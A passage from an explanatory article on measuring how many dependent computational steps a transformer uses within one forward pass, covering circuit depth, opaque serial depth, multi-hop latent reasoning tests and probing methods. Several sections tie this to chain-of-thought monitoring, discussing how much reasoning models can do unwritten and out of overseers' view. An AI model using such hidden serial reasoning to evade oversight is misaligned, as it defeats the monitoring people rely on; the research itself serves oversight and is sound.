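# Measuring how many dependent computational steps a transformer forward pass uses

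## Serial and parallel computation inside a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes text through a stack of similar layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers. The network takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. A forward pass is one run from the input tokens to one prediction. Some operations in a forward pass can happen in parallel, while others have to wait for an earlier result. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, so a computation in its top layer can build on a result from the layer below, which can build on a result from the layer below that, and so on down the stack. A trained model doesn't have to work this way, and its layers could instead make small contributions that hardly depend on one another. Researchers use several methods to try to determine which of these a model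 does and how long its chains of dependent computation are.

### What a layer does

Every token position has a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. A layer does not replace this vector. It computes something from it and adds the result. In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, layer $l$ performs four operations:

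$$a_l = \mathrm{SelfAttention}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$
$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and Norm rescales it. The attention sublayer moves information between positions by computing, for each token, a weighted mix of what other positions hold. The MLP sublayer (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on each position separately. The stream starts as $h_0$, a vector looked up for each input token. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each word in the vocabulary, and a final function converts the logits into probabilities. The view of the residual stream as a channel shared by all layers comes largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues,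 2021).

The MLP reads $\hat{h}_l$, which already includes the attention output of the same layer. If each sublayer counts as one step, one layer can therefore perform up to two steps in sequence, and 80 layers can perform up to 160. Counting elementary operations instead, as opaque serial depth does, gives far larger numbers for the same network, because each MLP multiplies, sums and applies a nonlinear function.

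Written out over all $L$ layers, the equations collapse into a sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

The terms of this sum must be computed in order, because each one is a function of the sum up to that point. But the equations don't determine how much a term would change if the earlier terms were different. That depends on what the model learned in training.

Information can move through this structure only upward, because each layer takes its input from the layer below, and forward through the text, because attention in these models looks only at the current position and earlier ones. Moving forward also requires moving up, because it happens inside an attention sublayer. For example, the information that position 3 holds on entering layer 10 can reach position 9 only after layer 10's attention sublayer. A longer prompt adds positions that work in parallel, but it adds no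 rounds of computation. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) point out in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a recurrent layer, by contrast, can pass its state from token to token without moving up, so a recurrent network's longest path grows with the number of tokens as well as the number of layers.

In a standard transformer, the last layer's output can reach the first layer only through the predicted token, which the model appends to the input for the next forward pass. Chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, uses this route and can extend a computation far beyond one pass.

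Looped transformers are an exception because they send the residual stream through the same layers more than once before producing a token. The machine-learning writer Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open-weight model that runs a stack of 22 layers twice. The 44 layers it applies in sequence limit its serial computation, although it stores weights for only 22.

### Available, required and used depth

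A dependent step is a computation that needs the result of an earlier one in the same forward pass. Available depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps that the architecture permits. Required depth is the length of the shortest chain that can solve a given task, and it is the same for every model. Used depth is the length of the longest chain that a trained model's answer to a given input relies on.

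Two ways of adding the same numbers can use equally many additions but differ in how many must happen in sequence. Take 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2 and 6. Adding from left to right gives the running totals 4, 8, 9, 14, 23, 25 and 31. This takes seven additions, and each one after the first needs the total before it. Adding in pairs gives 4, 5, 14 and 8 in the first round, 9 and 22 in the second, and 31 in the third. This also takes seven additions, but those within a round can happen at the same time, so the longest chain is three. For $n$ numbers, the longest chain is $n-1$ additions from left to right and $\log_2 n$, rounded up, in pairs. Both methods give the same sum for every input, so comparing inputs with outputs cannot show which one a system uses.

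The tree works because addition is associative, meaning that the grouping of the terms does not affect the result. Yau, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix-Scannable Models*, note that for an operation without this property the tree still yields a definite value, though perhaps a different one from the left-to-right calculation. For example, subtracting the same eight numbers from left to right gives −25, while subtracting them in pairs gives −1. The left-to-right result still does not require seven steps, because subtracting seven numbers in turn is the same as subtracting their sum. A tree that mixes additions and subtractions reaches −25 in three rounds. Since a formula that looks sequential can have a small required depth, it is risky to infer a task's required depth from how people usually do it.

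Suppose an 80-layer model could perform one round of additions per layer. Its available depth would be 80 and the task's required depth 3. Its used depth would be 3 if it had learned the tree and 7 if it had learned the chain. It might also have met this exact sum in training and stored the answer, in which case it could look up 31 in a single step. Required depth puts a floor under general methods, ones that work for every input, and a model can get below that floor on inputs it has memorized. In principle it could do so on all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues observe that a giant lookup table computes any function at low depth, and they exclude such tables by limiting the size of the circuit. (A real attention sublayer can average over all eight positions at once, so in sublayers the required depth of this sum may be as low as one. Depth figures are comparable only when they count the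 same kind of step.)

### Two layers with one dependent step or two

Because the residual stream is additive, each layer need not be a separate dependent step. Consider a toy network with two layers and a three-slot stream. The first slot holds the input, say 3, and the other two start at zero. Layer 1 doubles the first slot and writes 6 into the second. In a serial version of the network, layer 2 doubles the second slot and writes 12 into the third. In a parallel version, layer 2 instead multiplies the first slot by four and writes 12 into the third, without using layer 1's output. Both versions output the sum of the second and third slots, which is 18 here and six times the input in general.

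| | Serial version | Parallel version |
|---|---|---|
| Output on input 3 | 18 | 18 |
| Output with layer 2 removed | 6 | 6 |
| Output with layer 1 removed | 0 | 12 |
| Output with the second slot copied in from a run on input 5 | 30 | 22 |

Both versions use two layers, since removing either one spoils the answer, but only the serial version has two dependent steps. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are what the layers add, the serial version's final state is $h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0 + f_1(h_0))$. The parallel version's final state reduces to $h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_0)$, so its two layers could run simultaneously. Researchers who describe residual networks as ensembles of short paths are referring to structures like the parallel one. Real layers usually fall between the two, with an output that depends partly on the layers just below and partly on information that entered the stream much earlier.

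The last row of the table is an example of activation patching. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, saves an internal value from one run, substitutes it for the corresponding value in the other, and lets that run continue. On input 5, the second slot holds 10 and the output is 30. Copying that 10 into the run on input 3 changes the serial version's output from 18 to 30, because layer 2 doubles the new value. The parallel version's output rises only to 22, a third of the way to 30, because the second slot feeds the output directly but layer 2 still writes 12. A changed output therefore shows that something downstream used the patched value, but the experimenter has to check what a *later layer* wrote to show that the layer used it.

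In a language model the two inputs are usually a prompt and a counterfactual prompt, altered in one respect so that the correct answer changes. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, use short family stories. They take a story made up only of brothers and sisters and replace one relation, for instance "brother" with "father", so that the right answer becomes "uncle" or "aunt". Then they copy one position's residual stream at one layer from the original run into the altered run, and calculate how much of the original prediction returns:

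$$R = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{d_{\text{patched}} - d_{\text{altered}}}{d_{\text{original}} - d_{\text{altered}}}\right\}$$

Each $d$ is the logit of the originally predicted answer minus the logit of the answer predicted after the alteration. If $d$ is 4 in the original run, −2 in the altered run and 1 after patching, then $R$ is 0.5, because the patch reverses half of the drop in $d$. An $R$ of 1 means the patch reverses the full drop.

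### Two-hop questions and the bridge entity

Much of the evidence on serial computation in language models comes from questions that chain facts together. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya et al., 2024) gives the example "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Each lookup is called a hop. The first hop goes from the song to Stevie Wonder, and the second goes from him to his mother, Lula. Stevie Wonder is called the bridge entity, and the prompt never names him.

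Two-hop questions are useful for measuring dependent steps because the second lookup cannot begin until the first has supplied a name. The number of facts a question requires is a poor guide to the number of dependent steps. "What is the sum of the ages at which Mozart and Schubert died?" also requires two facts, but a model can retrieve both at once and then add them. Even a sum of four ages needs only one round of lookups and then some arithmetic, whereas a four-hop question needs four lookups in a row.

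A model can answer a two-hop question with a single lookup if its training data stated the combined fact, as it may have for the fact that Lula is the mother of the man who sang "Superstition". *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) rules this out by fine-tuning models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts whose combination they cannot have memorized. The models failed to combine two invented facts when they had to answer directly, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. The failure is hard to attribute to a shortage of layers, since both kinds of question have two hops and a given model has the same number of layers available for each.

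Neither a correct answer nor the presence of the bridge entity inside the model establishes that the model used that entity to reach its answer. Yang and colleagues tested recall and use of the bridge entity separately in Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate residual stream, to measure how strongly the model recalled "Stevie Wonder" partway through the prompt. Changing the prompt so that it described Stevie Wonder instead of someone else raised this recall about 70% of the time, against 50% by chance. Because this result is only correlational, they then intervened to strengthen the recall and checked whether the answer moved closer to the one the model gives when the prompt names Stevie Wonder. It did in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, against 25% by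 chance. The first effect grew with model size while the second stayed roughly flat, so larger models were better at identifying the singer but not clearly better at using the result.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites mechanistic analyses in which models retrieve the right bridge entity at the first hop, but the higher layers often fail to use it. The parallel toy network is an extreme case of this. Inspecting its second slot would reveal a correct intermediate result, but layer 2 never reads it.

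Patching tests for reliance directly, but what it shows depends on what the experimenter copies. Suppose the prompt asks for the mother of the singer of "Thriller", and the experimenter copies in the residual stream vector from just after the song title in a run about "Superstition". If the answer changes to Lula, later layers relied on something in that vector. It could have been the name Stevie Wonder, or it could have been the title "Superstition", in which case the later layers still had to look up both the singer and his mother.

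### Why the number matters

One reason to count a model's serial steps is to help oversee AI systems. Developers monitor models partly by reading their chains of thought, which works best if a model cannot do much serial reasoning without writing it down. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers track and report how much unwritten serial computation their architectures allow. The subject drew wide attention in September 2026, when press reports said that OpenAI had built looping into its model GPT-6 Astra. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports the fear that other companies would take the technique further. OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the depth of Astra's computation graph was "within a factor of two of GPT-4".

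That reply concerns available depth, and a model can come to use more of the depth it has. Subramani gave 24 multi-hop prompts to Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with written reasoning switched off. To answer one prompt, a model had to identify the inventor who gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. Subramani then lengthened the chain by describing Belgrade through the Danube, the Danube through the city of Ulm, and Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. Astra's accuracy fell to 70%, 62% and 20%, while Sol's never rose above 4%. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four to five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two to three. The test was informal, and accuracy alone doesn't show how the layers divided the work, but the results suggest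 that a cap on available depth is only a rough guide to what a model can do without written reasoning. On a broader set of tasks, Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how long people take on tasks that models complete half the time without written reasoning. That time has doubled about every 373 days, with a wide margin of error (167 to 691 days), and was about three minutes for GPT-5.5.

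The other reason concerns what developers gain from deeper models. Csordás and colleagues find that among 132 openly available base models, the deeper ones generally perform better, even after controlling for other aspects of scale. This could be because extra layers let a model compose results into computations that a shallower one cannot perform, or because they spread the same computation over more and smaller adjustments. Adding layers does not guarantee composition. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that in a series of pretraining runs, only the largest transformers, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, reached about 50% on a very simple two-hop question about birth years. Placing 500 tokens of unrelated text in the prompt removed most of their advantage over guessing. The same work notes that when models write out their reasoning, one that manages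 two hops per written step could, in principle, reason twice as deep in a text of the same length as one that manages a single hop.

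## Limits set by the architecture and by the task

Researchers can bound used depth without looking inside a model. Used depth cannot exceed the architecture's available depth, and the task's required depth gives a lower bound only if the model solves the task by a general method.

### Circuit depth

The number of layers is an obvious upper limit on the number of dependent steps, but it depends on what counts as a layer. Designers might disagree, for example, about whether to count the rescaling step separately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by using circuit depth, a measure from complexity theory. A circuit breaks a function into simple operations, called gates, which pass numbers along wires that never loop back. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. With one processor per gate, depth is also the time the computation takes, however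 many gates run in parallel.

The count depends on what a single gate may do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow associative operations on two numbers, such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger one. They also allow functions of one number that are smooth in pieces, such as the exponential, or the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. Because no gate can add more than two numbers, a sum of $n$ terms needs the tree of pairwise additions described earlier and costs $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up. A sum of 4,096 terms costs 12. The depth of a network that computes the function $f_\theta$ is then

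$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P)$$

Here $C$ ranges over all circuits that compute $f_\theta$ and have size at most polynomial in the number of parameters, and $P$ ranges over the paths through $C$. The definition assumes fixed, ordinary numerical precision.

The same work calculates the depth of a small example MLP with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a ReLU, which takes 2 steps. Each unit in the second multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies a ReLU (1 step), for 4 in total. The output unit multiplies four values by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), for 3. The depth of the network is therefore 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. If the hidden layers had 1,024 units instead of 4, each sum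 would take 10 steps instead of 2 and the total would be 25. Width adds few steps in this measure because the depth of a tree of additions grows only logarithmically with the number of terms.

### From circuit depth to opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat all the forward passes behind a written answer as one large circuit and mark the nodes that a human can read as interpretable. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path from one interpretable node to another with no interpretable node in between. In an ordinary transformer every token is an interpretable node, so the longest such path runs through a single forward pass with a full context window.

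They worked out bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the context:

| Model | Bound on opaque serial depth | At full context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | $4370 + 8\log_2 T$ | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | $6036 + 10\log_2 T$ | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | $8482 + 16\log_2 T$ | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $11322 + 20\log_2 T$ | 11,662 |

Doubling the context of the largest model adds only 20 steps, although it doubles the number of positions that work in parallel.

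These figures are upper bounds because a function's depth is at most that of any circuit that computes it, and finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable. The group's automatic calculator takes seconds instead of hours, but its bounds are about 28% higher, partly because it may count adding a constant after a sum as an extra step when the constant could be included in the sum. For Gemma 3 27B, it gives 14,856, a valid but looser bound than 11,662.

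Differences between two such bounds therefore need careful interpretation. The calculator gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took this to suggest that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower, though their mixture-of-experts example had only 28 layers and a 512-token sequence. Engels, McDougall and colleagues applied the same calculator to the next generation of Gemma models in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) and got the opposite order. The bound was 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B A4B and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which is not a mixture-of-experts model.

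The choice of end points can affect the bound far more than how the gates are counted. DiffusionGemma drafts a block of tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, passing both tokens and vectors from one revision to the next. If the vectors count as unreadable, its bound is 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they count as readable, the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times. In support of the lower figure, Engels and colleagues found that the model did as well on standard benchmarks when they reduced each vector to the eight tokens it weighted most heavily. The higher figure is also a worst case because it assumes all 48 revisions, and the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

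Sheffield and colleagues settle more of these choices in advance. In their version, a gate can be any function from two 32-bit values to one, and a circuit can have at most $10^{26}$ gates. A node counts as an end point only if it produces text (or code, images and the like) that the model learned to imitate in pretraining, and if later changes to the model haven't turned that output into a code for something else. For a standard transformer they arrive at

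$$\text{depth} \approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of the residual stream vector and $S$ the number of tokens. The logarithms come mostly from the long sums in the attention sublayer and the MLP. Of the constant 17, the attention heads account for 7, because the formula assumes that each head handles about 128 dimensions and $\log_2 128 = 7$. Another 2 come from the assumption that the MLP is four times as wide as the residual stream, since $\log_2 4 = 2$. Other designs change these two numbers.

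For 80 layers, a vector of 8,192 numbers and 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 52 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps per layer and 6,880 in all. Doubling the length of the vector would add less than 5%, while doubling the number of layers would double the total. As this would suggest, the measure correlates strongly with layer count across open-weight models. Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro have much more depth per layer than the rest. Sheffield and colleagues consider Kimi-K3's extra depth a real concern for oversight. They attribute DeepSeek-V4-Pro's to a flaw in their definition, because it comes from long chains of operations that involve very little computation. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps.

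### Why a ceiling does not measure use

All these bounds follow from the architecture alone, so they are the same for a network with random weights as for a trained one, and a trained one may not use the longest path at all. Sheffield and colleagues describe how developers can train a model to fold several written reasoning steps into a single forward pass. This training doesn't change the measure, although the model presumably does more serial work in that pass than before.

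Even the exact minimum circuit depth would not give used depth, which depends on how a particular network computes the function. The two toy networks in the previous section both multiply their input by six. One gate can do that, so both have a circuit depth of 1, yet the serial version relies on two dependent steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count circuit depth's independence from the implementation as an advantage, and it is one for comparing what architectures could compute. For used depth, the relevant upper bounds are the figures calculated from the network's own wiring, and these are very loose. They also can't be converted into hops, because a single layer accounts for dozens of elementary steps and looking up one fact may take several layers.

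### What a fixed number of layers cannot compute

Complexity theory also limits which problems a transformer can solve if its number of layers stays fixed as its input grows. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that earlier work showed such a transformer, without chain of thought, can solve only problems in the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$. Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve these problems using gates that compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes. The gates can take any number of inputs, so a longer sum doesn't add depth, whereas it does in the measures above. Li and colleagues show that if each number in the network also has a constant number of bits, the transformer can solve only problems in $\mathsf{AC}^0$, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates and cannot determine whether a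 long string contains an odd number of ones.

A transformer of constant depth can overcome this limit by writing out intermediate steps. With $T$ steps of chain of thought, it can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve. Li and colleagues also trained transformers on tasks that are hard to do in parallel, and chain of thought raised accuracy dramatically, especially for models with few layers. One task, iterated squaring, requires the model to square a number repeatedly. When each squaring keeps only the remainder after division by a large number whose factors are secret, there is no known way to skip ahead. Another task asks for the combined effect of a list of permutations, or reorderings. These can be combined in a tree because their grouping doesn't matter, but the tree gets deeper as the list gets longer. In this literature, a task is therefore "hard to do in parallel"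 if a constant number of rounds is not enough, even if it takes fewer rounds than there are items.

Some problems probably need more than a shallow tree. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning in Markov decision processes, a standard model of choosing actions when outcomes are uncertain. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size cannot solve it. But none of these results gives a number for a particular model. An 80-layer transformer with a limited context might solve every instance that fits in its window without contradicting the theorems.

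### Eight hops in three rounds

A chain of lookups can take fewer sequential steps than it has hops if all the links are in the prompt. Suppose a prompt describes lockers that each contain the label of another: H contains I, G contains H, and so on back to A, which contains B. (The order matters because attention cannot look ahead.) The task is to find the label eight hops after A. Opening the lockers in turn takes eight steps. Alternatively, the links stored at all the lockers' positions in the prompt can be updated in parallel, with each link replaced in every round by the link held by the locker it points to.

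| Locker | Link in the prompt | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | E | I |
| C | D | E | G | – |
| E | F | G | I | – |
| G | H | I | – | – |

At the start of round 3, A points to E, and E points to I, four hops further on. A then copies E's link, so it points to I. Each round doubles the distance a link covers, so three rounds cover eight hops and ten rounds cover 1,024.

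*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) proves that a transformer can do this. In its version of the task, a hop goes from a token to the token after the most recent earlier occurrence of the same token. A transformer with $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers and one attention head per layer can make $k$ such hops, so 5 layers are enough for 8 hops and 11 layers for 1,000. If $k$ is not a power of two, the jumps can follow its binary digits, so that 11 hops become jumps of 8, 2 and 1. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) uses this argument to prove a similar result for a kind of attention that needs less computation.

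The 2024 work also gives evidence that much shallower solutions don't exist. If a conjecture about parallel computing holds, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$. This bound applies to transformers in which the vector length times the number of heads grows more slowly than $k$. In a large language model, the vector alone has thousands of entries, so the result doesn't exclude a shallower solution for a chain of eight.

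Doubling is much harder when the facts are in the model's weights. In the locker example, the model can compute C's two-hop link before anything has reached C, because C has a position in the prompt. A question about the mother of the singer of "Superstition" doesn't name Stevie Wonder, so it has no position where the model could prepare his link in advance. The model could cover two hops at once if it had stored the combined fact, but the number of combinations quickly becomes too large to store. A million entities with 100 relations each make 100 million single facts, 10 billion two-hop combinations and a trillion three-hop ones. A model could still store the combinations that people often mention, but a long chain of obscure facts is better evidence of serial computation than an equally long chain of links in the prompt.

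### When a correct answer sets a floor

A correct answer to an $n$-hop question shows that the model made $n$ lookups in sequence only if it could not have reached the answer by a shorter route, the most basic of which is guessing. In the birth-year test in *Physics of Language Models*, a random guess is right a third of the time, so a model that worked out a quarter of the questions and guessed the rest would score 50%.

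It is harder to rule out that a model answers from memory. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues use questions such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might get this right because "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" often occur in the same texts, or because the United States is a common answer. They therefore left out questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

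Parallel work can also shorten the chain of dependent steps. For example, a model asked for the element whose atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death could retrieve the elements for many plausible ages while it is still retrieving his age, then select the matching one. Only the selection would depend on his age. This becomes less practical as the range of possible intermediate answers grows.

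If a test excludes all these routes and the model wrote nothing down, the model's correct answers establish a minimum number of dependent lookups. This minimum applies to the set of questions as a whole, because no test can prove that a model had not memorized one particular answer. It also doesn't show how many layers each lookup took. A wrong answer doesn't establish a maximum, because the model may not know one of the facts, or may fail to combine facts that it knows, as the models in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* did when both facts were invented.

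### How many hops models manage without writing

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, built a test that makes it harder for models to guess answers or skip hops. Most of its questions chain unrelated facts through numbers. One requires adding Michael Faraday's age at death to 1900, finding the actor who won the Oscar for a film released in that year, and giving the actor's birth year. For each question type, the most common final answer and the most common intermediate answer are each right less than 5% of the time. Greenblatt also avoided phrases that practically name the bridge entity, such as "the 17th US president" for Andrew Johnson, which is so common that recognizing it hardly counts as a hop.

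The models had to answer immediately. In some runs, the prompt contained filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 300) between the question and the answer.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The older GPT-4 reached 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three, and no model did much better than chance on four. Gemini 3 Pro's 34% on three hops is well above what guessing could produce, so it probably made three lookups in sequence on many of the questions. The model has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt supplied the start of its reply and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt still sees a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden, which would weaken this inference.

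Greenblatt also tested questions that need several facts but not in sequence, such as the sum of an atomic number and someone's age at death. Models were better at adding $N$ facts than at chaining $N$ hops, though by less than Greenblatt had expected. Accuracy fell sharply when a question required one more dependent lookup. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the right sum of two facts 85.7% of the time, but only 7.3% of its answers were right when it had to name the element whose atomic number equals that sum. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. The two sets of questions drew on nearly the same facts, so missing knowledge is unlikely to explain the drop.

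Opus 4.5 did far better when the prompt supplied the facts as tables. When the prompt repeated the question and tables, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions. This fits the argument about doubling, though the improvement may only show that matching text in the prompt is easier for the model than recalling a fact.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored much higher. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that it correctly answered all 1,000 questions in a lookup test with chains of up to ten hops, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5. If the prompt supplies the links, as the name of the test suggests, doubling could cover ten hops in four rounds, so the perfect score is evidence of at least about four rounds, not ten. Subramani's estimate of four to five hops for Astra comes from recalled facts, for which this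 shortcut is much less plausible. One of those questions required the model to go from a description of Japan's flag to the country's national drink, then to the grain used to brew it, and then to a famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters. Astra answered correctly every time and GPT-5.6 Sol 5% of the time. Subramani wrote the questions for the test, which makes memorized answers unlikely, but acknowledges that Astra may have skipped steps in some of them. The hop labels in Subramani's charts may also be one too low.

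### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler tokens only lengthen the prompt, so they add positions but no rounds of computation. In the formula of Sheffield and colleagues, they affect only the term $\lceil\log_2 S\rceil$, which covers the summation inside attention. Gemini's rise from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions therefore cannot come from extra rounds. It must already have had enough layers for the additional questions it answered correctly, and failed them without filler for some other reason. A low score on a plain prompt is therefore only weak evidence that a model has too few layers.

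In Greenblatt's hop tests, repeating the question helped about as much as adding filler. Repetition probably helps because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. In "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", "mother" comes before the song title, so the computation at that position can't use the title. In a second copy of the question, every position can attend to the complete first copy.

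*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did equally well with and without filler tokens on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks, and warns against assuming that larger models would behave the same way. But in December 2025, Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that filler raised the accuracy of a newer model, Opus 4.5, from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) finds that the gains grow with the length of the filler, then level off, and shrink at very long lengths. The effect also depends on the task. For Astra, 500 counting tokens added about 12 percentage points on competition mathematics, but ten lowered its score by about 14 points on a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming.

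It is less clear what models do with the extra positions. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activations, on the filler positions. From layer 15 onwards, the probes recovered information about the task better when the filler was animal names than when it was Fibonacci numbers or there was no filler, but a model may not use everything a probe can read. In one setting, the benefit could not have come from computation specific to the question. The filler may instead have helped by changing where the model directed its attention or by moving the answer to a later position.

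## The layer at which an intermediate result can first be read

Accuracy on multi-hop questions can set a minimum number of dependent lookups, but it doesn't show which layers perform them. To investigate this, researchers read the residual stream layer by layer and record where each result first appears. If a model answers "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" in two steps, the name Stevie Wonder should appear at an earlier layer than his mother's name. The layer recorded for each name depends heavily on the method used to read the residual stream.

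### Four ways to read the residual stream

The simplest trained classifier, or probe, is linear. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write it as

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(A h_l + b)$$

where $h_l$ is the vector at one token position as it enters layer $l$, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. To find out when a model identifies a singer, a researcher would run it on many prompts about songs, save the vectors at layer $l$, label each with the right singer, and fit $A$ and $b$ to some of the examples. The probe's accuracy on the remaining examples measures how much a linear function can recover from that layer. Each layer gets its own probe. Because a probe can only choose among the labels in its training data, it suits small sets, such as the days of the week, better than people's names.

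The logit lens needs no training because it uses the model's own output matrix, $W_U$. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, derive it from the sum that makes up the residual stream. The model's final logits are

$$\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1}(a_k + m_k)\Big)\,W_U$$

and the logit lens leaves out everything that the remaining layers add:

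$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_l) = \mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,W_U$$

The lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but not for some other models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gives no plausible predictions before layer 21, and in most layers the average probabilities it assigns to words are 4 to 5 bits away from those of the final output. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits. The lens can fail because the later layers add something that isn't zero on average, or because the model represents the same information differently at different depths.

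The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a learned matrix and a learned offset for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Belrose and colleagues trained $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Because the target is the model's own output rather than the correct answer, training does little to teach the lens facts that the model hasn't learned. They also removed individual directions from the residual stream at layer 18 of Pythia 410M, and found that directions that influenced the lens more tended to influence the model more (a rank correlation of 0.89). The training target is a drawback for reading a bridge entity, though. The token after "Superstition" in the example is a quotation mark or "is", so training a lens to predict it doesn't reward preserving the singer's name.

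Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, use a language model as the readout. They run the model on the original prompt and save the vector $h_i^l$ at position $i$ and layer $l$. Then they run it on a second prompt that contains a placeholder, and replace the placeholder's vector at layer $l^*$:

$$\bar{h}_{i^*}^{\,l^*} \leftarrow f(h_i^l)$$

The function $f$ can leave the vector unchanged. The second run continues from the inserted vector and generates text. When the goal is to identify an entity, the second prompt contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, followed by "x". The model continues the pattern by describing what the inserted vector represents. For the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna, the vectors from layers 1 and 2 produced "Country in the United Kingdom". The vector from layer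 5 produced a description of the title held by the Prince of Wales's wife, and only the vector from layer 6 produced text identifying Diana herself.

A Patchscope can find information that a linear probe misses. In a test on GPT-J, an older open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, it identified a company's chief executive from the company's vector 47.8% of the time, against 5.0% for the probe. Across 12 such tasks, it was significantly better on six and worse on one. But Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the patch can add information that the vector did not hold. A vector that represents only the company may be enough for those layers to look up the chief executive. This is a serious problem for counting hops, because the readout may itself perform the hop that the researcher is trying to locate.

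### The first decodable layer

The first decodable layer of a variable $v$ at token position $p$ is the lowest layer at which the readout's score for $v$ reaches a chosen threshold $\tau$:

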